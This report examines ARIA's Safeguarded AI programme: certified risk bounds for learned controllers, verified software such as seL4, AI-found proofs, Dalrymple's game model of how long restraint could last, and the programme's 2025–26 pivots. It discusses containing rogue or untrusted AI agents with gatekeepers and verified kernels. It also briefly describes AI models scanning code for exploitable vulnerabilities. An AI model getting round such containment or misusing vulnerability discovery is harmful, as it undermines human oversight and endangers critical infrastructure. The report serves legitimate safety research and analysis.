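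The programme's other response is to make society harder to damage. Dalrymple's call already aimed to reduce humanity's vulnerability to "rogue AIs" to an acceptable level, and Ammann has since made resilience the priority. If verified software and better-protected infrastructure stopped nine out of ten attempts by the tenth developer's system, the risk would fall from 1% to 0.1%. That would reduce the risk far more than tightening the other nine certificates. But the remaining 0.1% would depend on a system nobody has modelled, so it would be an estimate rather than a proved bound.

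## What has been verified so far, and at what scale?

Most learned controllers with a certified risk bound run in simulations with only a handful of state variables. Žikelić and colleagues set the pattern in 2022 with three tasks, each with random disturbances: steering a two-variable system into a target region, balancing an inverted pendulum, and guiding an agent past two obstacles. The controller and its certificate were both neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each. With two inputs and one output, such a network has 17,025 parameters. The algorithm had three hours to find a controller and a certificate that the verifier accepted.

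They ran it with several required probabilities of success and reported the highest one it could certify. The table also includes the nine-room task that Žikelić and colleagues tackled a year later.

| Task | State variables | Certified probability of success | Risk bound | Result of a simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | 2 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 7.9% | 47.9% |
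| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 9.6% | Failed |
| Nine rooms, in three stages | 2 | 33% | 67% | Failed |

Even the lowest of these risk bounds is 670 times the limit of 10⁻⁴ in Dalrymple's sample specification. The controllers may be much safer than their bounds, because an upper bound can be loose if the certificate is poor. On the pendulum, the simpler method trained a certificate only to show that the system reaches its target, then derived a safety figure from it, which gave a risk bound of 52% instead of 8%. Badings and colleagues later certified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%, so strict limits are attainable on small problems.

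A gatekeeper may also receive a controller that someone else has already trained. Žikelić and colleagues tested something close to this by training controllers only briefly and then searching for certificates. With the controllers fixed, the search failed on all three tasks. When the algorithm could also adjust the controllers, it certified 96.7% for the two-variable system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Some of the fixed controllers may have been unsafe, so the failures may not all reflect weaknesses in the method. Still, they suggest that developers should train controllers with certification in mind rather than consider it only after training.

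In all of these experiments, the algorithm was given the equations of the simulated system and the noise distribution, so model error couldn't arise.

### Work since 2025

According to *VeRecycle* (2025), the loop of learner and verifier was still the state of the art in May 2025. The paper looks for ways to reuse a certificate after the system has changed, which could save a lot of work on a power grid whenever a station closes for maintenance. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) covers random systems that change continuously rather than in steps. It trains the controller and the certificate together, so that the certificate's conditions guide the controller from the start.

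*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) extends certificates to more complicated specifications. It bounds the probability that a system meets a requirement such as power always returning after an outage.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) connects certificates with value functions, which reinforcement learning already uses to predict future rewards. If the only "reward" is 1 for a blackout, the exact value function is the probability of a blackout, which was the best possible certificate in the earlier example of a strained grid. A learned value function is only approximate, so a verifier would still have to check it.

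### Compared with a national grid

Each of the certified tasks above has only two state variables. Great Britain has to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries to its power system over the next decade, according to *ARIA SAGEflex*, PSAL Oxford's page for an ARIA-funded energy project. PSAL Oxford considers even ordinary central control of so many devices infeasible because of the computing and communication required. The group proposes using many learning agents that coordinate with one another, but adds that this technique lacks safety guarantees, which keeps grid operators from adopting it.

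Operators don't need to track every battery, because a model can treat a million of them as a few large groups. But somebody then has to show that the simplification leaves out nothing dangerous, such as all the batteries starting to charge in the same second. Mehmood and colleagues' black-box simplex handled 240 variables, but without random disturbances, so it did not calculate a probability of failure.

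### Compared with a frontier language model

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about ten million times as many as the networks that Žikelić and colleagues certified. Developers often don't publish the size of current frontier models.

The lack of a mathematical model of the system's surroundings may be a bigger obstacle than size. The pendulum's state consists of an angle and a speed, and a short equation describes how they change. For a chatbot, the state would have to include the conversation, the user, and whatever the user does with the answer. Nobody has equations for how those change, so even a much faster verifier would have nothing to check the network against.

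*The Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that present methods can't give strong assurance about frontier systems, and that still looks right. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such assurance than the work on controllers because it deals with language models, but its bound covers only a judge's assessment of the text. The newer certificates for controllers all need a mathematical description of the environment.

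### What have ARIA's teams produced?

Nine teams across the UK received funding for the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The energy project SAGEflex set out to build a graded series of test problems and a software platform for training and comparing controllers. The platform would later have to support the gatekeeper workflow.

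PSAL Oxford lists two main results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a learning method that coordinates large numbers of flexible devices while respecting the network's limits. The other is a demonstration of how AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency, using a learned controller that adjusts how much power the processors may draw. The group's description mentions no certificate for either. A verifier might one day check controllers like these, and the test problems could show how large a system verifiers can handle.

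In logistics, the start-up HASH leads SAILS, a project on the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, then built a library of mathematical models of the processes they described. The team also runs pilots with companies. In a June 2026 interview for ARIA's *HASH* (2026), HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, said that progress over the next year would mean moving from technical foundations to real-world applications.

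ARIA had also invited proposals on clinical trials and telecommunications networks, but its programme page describes no results from either.

None of these teams appears to have delivered a verified risk bound for a system in operation, and ARIA doesn't report one. ARIA has dropped the second phase of funding for physical systems, though existing projects will run to their scheduled end and a few may be extended. In its description of the applications strand, ARIA wrote that the programme's success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain", which has not yet been shown for power grids or supply chains.

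The theory teams have produced more, as one would expect at this stage. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. Together they are meant to produce a single dissertation-length document defining the languages in which people and AI systems will write world models, specifications and certificates. Capucci and Myers, whose algebra for combining certificates appeared in 2026, each lead a project. Giacobbe leads one on supermartingale certificates for specifications about how events unfold over time, and Abate leads one on certifying AI agents. Another Oxford project, led by Nobuko Yoshida, is developing a theory of probabilistic communication between autonomous components, according to the University of Oxford.

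These results help people state bounds and combine proofs, but they don't yet amount to a working toolkit. In May 2026, Ammann described the languages, the proof database and the user interface as things the programme was still trying to build. She points readers to one tool that already exists, CatColab, the Topos Institute's online environment for writing formal models together.

The newest projects have hardly begun. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity teams, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *All Insights* dates the article about them to 29 October 2026. In a further call, ARIA asks for software components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. The proofs would be absolute under stated assumptions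 about the attacker, so even complete success wouldn't produce a bound on the probability of harm.

### seL4 and the helicopter

The cybersecurity teams have much better precedents to build on than the energy teams. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that, for every possible input, its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification requires.

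The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, or roughly one person-year for every 435 lines. At that rate, a million-line program would take 2,300 person-years. Ammann observes that proof effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system, so the true figure could be higher.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. Researchers can prove some of these assumptions. Xavier Leroy, for example, described a verified C compiler in the same year. But we still have to assume that the physical chip works correctly.

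HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested verified software on real vehicles. Its red teams attacked systems including a helicopter able to carry a pilot, and the verified components, such as seL4, withstood the attacks. In one test, the attackers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that handled the camera, but they couldn't reach the rest of the system. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS at DARPA, is now ARIA's chief executive.

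A red-team exercise has the usual limits of a test, but it is a valuable addition to a proof because attackers don't confine themselves to what the proof covers. If the compiler or the hardware had broken the proof's assumptions in some easily exploitable way, the attackers might have found it.

Much of the helicopter's software was never proved correct. The kernel was designed to keep a compromised part from interfering with the others, so a small amount of verified code protected a large amount of ordinary code. The same design should help to contain AI agents. A verified kernel can stop an agent from reading memory it isn't allowed to access, but it can't check whether a permitted command will black out a city.

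Verified software also needs upkeep, because parts of a proof may stop working when programmers change the code. The 20 person-years for seL4 therefore covered only a first version. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) recommends an article about NOVA for insight into how engineers maintain and repair proofs. NOVA is a hypervisor (a program that lets several operating systems share one machine) that the company BlueRock specified and proved correct.

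### Has AI made proofs cheap?

AI systems have become much better at finding formal proofs. In November 2025, Thomas Hubert and colleagues described Google DeepMind's AlphaProof in *Nature*. The system learned by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proof checker accepts or rejects every step. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although some solutions took days of computing. In April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover that learned to break a theorem into smaller goals and prove them separately.

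Reinforcement learning suits this task unusually well because the proof checker immediately and reliably accepts or rejects each attempt. An AI system can make a million attempts and learn from the few that pass. Dalrymple expected this kind of ability to keep improving without ARIA's money, and said in a conversation published by ARIA (2025) that many of the capabilities the machine-learning strand was supposed to develop would probably arrive soon anyway.

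AI has made equally striking progress in writing software. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That is nearly twice as much code as seL4 contained in 2009, but the test did not require Claude to prove anything about the code.

It is less clear how much AI reduces the work of verifying a large program. If it cut the work by 99%, a project like seL4 would take one person about ten weeks instead of 20 years, and proofs could become routine for security-critical software. Olympiad problems are poor evidence for such a reduction, because they have short statements and proofs of a few pages at most, whereas the proof of a kernel consists of thousands of connected lemmas, many of which have to change if the design changes. ARIA treats the claim as a hypothesis, which the eight new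 projects are meant to test.

### Who writes the theorem?

People translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof tried to solve them. Translating a competition problem is a small job, and a mathematician can check the result in minutes. The bioinformatics toolkit was even easier to specify, because the original program already determined what the new one should do.

Before a power grid or a supply chain can be verified, somebody has to find out how it works and write that down. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, accepts that AI may speed up the search for proofs but writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". Her thesis lists as further reading a March 2026 paper in which S. K. Lahiri calls formalising people's intentions a "grand challenge" for reliable coding.

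HASH's experience with medicines is the best evidence from inside the programme. Vilkinsons told ARIA that company data is often messy or incomplete, and may lack the decisions that shape how a supply chain works. Experts carry much of this knowledge in their heads. A process that looks like ten steps on a chart may have fifty, with twenty branches and several emergency procedures.

If each of the twenty branches offers two options, and any combination is possible, the process can take more than a million routes. A computer can easily check that many, but only if the branches are in the model. If an expert forgets to mention one, half of the routes are missing from the model, and a faster prover can't make up for this because its proof would still cover only the other half.

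AI can also help with this work by reading documents, drafting models, and asking experts about cases they haven't mentioned. HASH is building an interface for such exchanges between people and AI systems. So far, the evidence consists of pilots and interviews, which provide no measure as clear as an olympiad score. Even specialists sometimes misunderstand one another. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer, said it can take a while before people notice that they mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

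## How realistic are the timelines?

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis sets three goals with very different timescales. He wanted a demonstration in one narrow domain by the end of the programme. He also wanted a gatekeeper workflow that would suit many domains. His most ambitious goal was a safe path to transformative AI, which he thought could change the world more than the industrial revolution did, in under 15 years.

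The programme began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027, so the demonstration had to fit into about three and a half years. Theorists had to define the languages for models and proofs, programmers had to implement them, a machine-learning team had to train a controller, and an applications team had to compare it with existing operations. Dalrymple looked for problems that come in many sizes, from almost trivial to large enough to be a "game-changer", so that teams could show progress early. He also planned for the applications teams to draft models by hand before the software existed. But most of the work depended on earlier steps. Applications for the machine-learning grant closed on 1 October 2025, according to ARIA, so the winner would have had little more than two years to set up a non-profit, hire researchers and produce a certified controller.

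The general workflow needed much more than one good controller. Dalrymple wanted a common framework for modelling languages that are now largely separate, from differential equations to the diagrams computer scientists use for concurrent processes. Models from different domains also had to fit together, because an epidemic lockdown, for instance, changes electricity demand. He set no date for this goal. In the revised thesis, he wrote that ARIA's research could open up new approaches to safety and governance in 3 to 10 years, which would mean between 2027 and 2034.

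The safe path to transformative AI also required agreement among competitors. Scientists around the world would have to accept that developers can use frontier AI solely inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs. It would only then be safe to release superhuman AI agents without these restrictions. Until then, governments and companies would have to hold back, and Dalrymple used a simple game to estimate how long they might be willing to wait.

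### Why under 15 years?

The game has two players, who could be countries or companies. Each chooses once between mainstream AI and "safe design", which means AI with quantitative guarantees. In Dalrymple's payoffs, an accident is worth 0 to both players. If there is no accident, winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1, and losing to a mainstream opponent is worth 0.1.

Safe design is costly because, for the first T years, it earns only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn. The fraction of the total value that it keeps is

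α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

where γ makes later years count for less. Dalrymple used a discount rate of 5.33%, the US federal funds rate at the time, so γ = 1/1.0533. For the situation he hoped a successful programme would create, he set T at 10 years and α₀ at 16.9%. Nearly 60% of the discounted value then comes after the first ten years, and

α ≈ 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

He set the risk of an accident at 0.6% for safe design and 50% for mainstream AI, and gave a safe player a 5% chance of winning against a mainstream one. The expected payoffs are:

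| A player who chooses | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Two safe players get 0.66 each. If one defects to mainstream AI, it wins the race 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, so they contribute 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. In the other 5% of cases the safe player wins, and the defector's share of that outcome adds about 0.03. The total of 0.51 is less than 0.66, so neither player gains by defecting alone, and mutual safety is stable.

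Dalrymple doesn't give payoffs for a restricted period of 20 years, but they follow from his formulas. The fraction α falls to 0.46. Two safe players then get about 0.46 each, while a lone defector gets about 0.50, so mutual safety is no longer stable. Both players would still prefer it to the 0.28 they each get if both choose mainstream AI. At the 30 years and 3% that Dalrymple took as the perception in 2024, two safe players would get only 0.23 each, so they wouldn't want an agreement even if somebody could enforce it.

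With his other inputs unchanged, mutual safety stops being stable after about 17 years if the players keep 16.9% of the value during the restricted period, and after about 14 years if they keep 5%. His conditions of "under 15 years" and "over 5%" roughly follow from these results, but meeting both doesn't always make mutual safety stable. If the restricted period lasts 15 years, the players have to keep nearly 9% of the value.

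A stable agreement may also never form. In the ten-year case, it is also stable for both players to use mainstream AI, because a player who switches to safe design alone drops from 0.28 to 0.08. Safe design is therefore worth choosing only if a player is at least 57% confident that the other will choose it too. With more players, such confidence is harder to reach. A developer who is 90% confident in each of nine rivals, and treats their choices as independent, should be only 39% confident that all nine will choose safe design.

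### How much depends on the inputs?

The 15-year limit seems to depend heavily on the inputs. The next table shows the results of the same formulas with one input changed at a time.

| Change to Dalrymple's inputs | Longest restricted period for which mutual safety is stable |
|---|---|
| None (16.9% of value kept) | 17 years |
| Safe design has a 10% accident risk instead of 0.6% | 15 years |
| Mainstream AI has a 30% accident risk instead of 50% | 8 years |
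| Mainstream AI has a 10% accident risk | 2 years |
| Discount rate of 1% instead of 5.33% | 91 years |
| Discount rate of 20% | 5 years |

Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk as the "minimally confident" figure for a question with two possible answers, not as an estimate from evidence. He recognised how much the figure matters and included a chart of how the game changes as the risk rises. But players who believe the risk is 10% would defect from any agreement that lasts much more than two years, and plenty of people who run AI companies or governments may believe it is around that level.

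The discount rate matters just as much. A government that cares about the distant future might wait for decades, while a start-up that needs to repay its investors might not wait even five years. The formula also assumes that unconstrained AI would earn the same amount every year from the start. If earnings grew quickly instead, more of the total value would come after the restricted period, so waiting would give up a smaller share of it.

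The risk of safe design makes little difference. Raising it from 0.6% to 10% shortens the longest stable period by less than three years (though a 10% chance of a global disaster would be unacceptable for other reasons). Within this model, better evidence about the dangers of mainstream AI would therefore do more for cooperation than a tighter bound on the risk of safe design.

The model also assumes two identical players who each choose once, whereas real players can watch each other, renegotiate, cheat in secret or copy each other's technology. So it supports the general point that a short wait with a decent income is easier to agree on than a long wait with hardly any, but it gives little reason to think that 14 years would be acceptable and 18 would not.

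### The end of the machine-learning strand

The machine-learning strand was supposed to supply AI systems that draft world models, find certificates and train controllers that a verifier can approve. ARIA funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then invited anyone to compete for a single £18 million grant, which it never awarded.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained the decision. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also exceeded expectations. He thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before. He told colleagues he would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's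 chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

The argument is convincing for some of the strand's tasks. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems better at mathematics and programming, which should help with proofs and drafting models. The argument is less convincing for training controllers. Dalrymple had wanted general methods for producing controllers that perform well, carry a guarantee for a limited period and come with a more strongly verified backup. Far fewer customers are likely to ask AI companies for such methods.

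Coding agents may soon be able to develop such methods, but somebody still has to give them the task, obtain a realistic model of a grid or factory, and compare the certified controller with uncertified ones. The strand would have funded a team to make this comparison, which ARIA doesn't appear to have assigned to anyone else. The cancellation saved money on abilities that others may supply, but it removed the main funding for one of the demonstrations in the 2024 plan.

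The change also made the work more open. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted the machine-learning team to keep its models and most of its algorithms secret, because they could make AI easier to misuse. The tooling strand, which received the £18 million, publishes its software for anyone to use. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their next models on it, because a proof has to cover every case, which makes it harder to fake than a program that passes a set of tests. If they do, proofs may become easy to produce sooner than ARIA could have managed alone.

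### From power grids to firewalls

The applications strand changed next. The 2024 plan was to follow the small early projects with two to four full teams, each using the finished tools in a different domain. ARIA dropped the call for these teams in 2026 because, according to the programme page, it no longer thinks the riskiest models might stay out of public reach. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of selling powerful AI, in which customers would receive a verified solution to a specific problem instead of chatting with a general-purpose model. That would reduce the overall risk only if people couldn't get an equally dangerous model elsewhere.

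In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration of the new direction was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between two points on the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for such connections, but many now go over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The specification might require the firewall to block any message without a valid signature. A firewall is a sensible thing to verify on a short timescale because the rule is easy to state, the program can be small, and an operator can install it without replacing the equipment behind it.

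By the summer of 2026, the firewall had become one idea among many. In a letter inviting applications, Ammann listed verified components that operators can add at the edge of an existing network, as well as operating systems, browsers, compilers, the software that runs AI training, and proof checkers. ARIA hasn't reported a finished firewall.

ARIA had offered £20 million in that call and awarded slightly more. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, a further round opened on 4 September 2026 and offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The cut-off was 31 October, with decisions by 30 November. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may fund none in a given round. A team that starts on 1 December 2026 has thirteen months until the programme ends, enough for seven of its eight-week sprints.

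Seven sprints could be enough to verify a useful piece of software, especially if AI finds most of the proofs. They would probably not be enough for a grid controller, even if ARIA wanted to fund one. Researchers have certified risk bounds for learned controllers only on tasks with a few variables. A team would also need a grid operator willing to share data and eventually try the system.

### Is a risk bound still the target?

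ARIA hasn't announced that it is giving up on upper bounds for the probability of harm, and Ammann keeps them as one kind of specification in her May 2026 thesis. But the first applications are mostly software, where proofs are usually absolute rather than probabilistic. This suggests that the risk bound has gone from the programme's main goal to one feature of its toolkit, and that nobody in the programme will prove one for a system in real use before 2028.

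Ammann's description of progress supports this reading. She wants to move from deterministic models to probabilistic ones, and then to models that also allow for Knightian uncertainty. She also wants to move from software alone to software that controls physical equipment. The original target combined the harder cases, Knightian uncertainty and control of physical equipment. Ammann defines success within the programme's lifetime more broadly than Dalrymple does, as credible demonstrations on important systems and a toolkit that makes them possible. She expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends.

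Some evidence points against this interpretation. At least eight of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists have titles about probability, randomness or supermartingales, so ARIA is still funding the mathematics of risk bounds. It also still names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials as possible domains for a demonstration. Ammann asks whether the programme should open another call for applications in 2027, which could in principle bring physical systems back, but the winners would have only a few months before the programme's planned end.

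The new order of work makes sense given how little time is left. Verified software is useful by itself, and a gatekeeper would need it anyway, because a correct risk bound is of little use if an attacker can replace the controller. But building a verified firewall wouldn't answer the three objections Dalrymple set out to address in 2024, and the programme may end without a clear answer to any of them.

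### Cheaper proofs, less time

Rapid AI progress makes proofs easier to produce but leaves less time to use them. Both effects shaped the decisions of November 2025, when Dalrymple also argued that ARIA needed to make an impact sooner.

How much time faster proofs save depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose that certifying a grid controller takes ten years of work, with six spent on proofs and four on finding out how the grid behaves and writing the specification. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster, the total falls to just over four years, and making them a million times faster would hardly reduce it further. For a firewall, the specification might take only one of the ten years, so the same hundredfold speedup would cut the total to about thirteen months.

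AI can speed up the modelling too, but some of it takes place outside a computer. Engineers have to install instruments, wait for rare weather, or persuade companies to hand over their data. Making proofs easier to produce will therefore probably help most with software, and much less with the physical systems for which a probability bound is most useful.

Attackers benefit from better AI almost at once. Ammann reports that Anthropic's recent models found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the Linux kernel since 2003. The method was mostly a short script that prompted a model to read each file, find a weakness and check that it worked, with some guidance from experts. A defender with the same model can find the same weaknesses, but then has to repair them without interrupting a hospital or a power station. She compares this to the millennium bug, which programmers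 fixed before it could do much harm, except that this time nobody knows the deadline.

Verification could end the race between attackers and defenders for some programs by ruling out whole classes of weakness in advance. For many others it will arrive too late, because operators have to install the verified version before attackers exploit the old one. ARIA can pay for the proof, but an electricity company with twenty-year-old equipment may take longer to install the verified software than the team took to verify it.

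### What Dalrymple and his critics expect

Dalrymple told the Guardian in January 2026 that "we may not have time to get ahead of it from a safety perspective", as the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. He also warned that society can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). He predicted that AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026, and that machines would do most economically valuable tasks within five years.

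His remark was about AI safety in general, not gatekeepers in particular, but it is hard to reconcile with the longest of the 2024 timelines. If machines can do most valuable work by about 2031, a restricted period that started in 2024 and lasted nearly 15 years would then have up to eight years left. Governments and companies would have to keep a very profitable technology inside verified systems for all that time, or the verified systems would have to mature much faster than Dalrymple assumed.

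Dickson doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough, and he doesn't expect strong guarantees against the main AI threats any time soon. He also thinks AI will do little to make such guarantees easier until it is too late for them to help. Defenders reply that AI's help doesn't have to wait for superintelligence, because much weaker systems can already search for proofs and draft models.

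The defenders have a stronger case than the critics on proofs, where AI has improved faster than even Dalrymple expected. They can point to much less progress in modelling physical systems, which was Dickson's main concern.

Ammann also recognises that the period in which AI systems can help may be short, because they have to be capable enough to do most of the work and still reliable enough for people to direct. She leaves open whether developers should assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". If the models do, the people she hopes will build on the toolkit have about three years after the programme ends. If they don't, AI systems could become too untrustworthy to draft world models just when demand for verified systems is highest.

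### Without an international agreement

The safe path described in 2024 depended on a timely consensus on gatekeepers, which Ammann now considers less likely. Without that consensus, a rival who hasn't agreed to wait can release an unrestricted system at any time, so it makes little difference whether the technical work would take 10 years or 17.

Making society more resilient works even without an agreement. In Dalrymple's game, a player who chooses safe design alone gets only 0.08, the worst result in the table. But a water company that installs a verified firewall is safer from the first day, even if no other company does the same. The 15-year limit therefore doesn't apply to this kind of work, and a firewall installed a year late still protects against later attacks.

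However, Dalrymple wanted the safe path to do more than improve resilience. He wanted it to reduce the danger from rogue AIs so far that people could safely release superhuman agents without restrictions. Hardening a few important programs by the end of 2027 would be a modest step towards that, and Ammann's thesis contains no new date for the rest.
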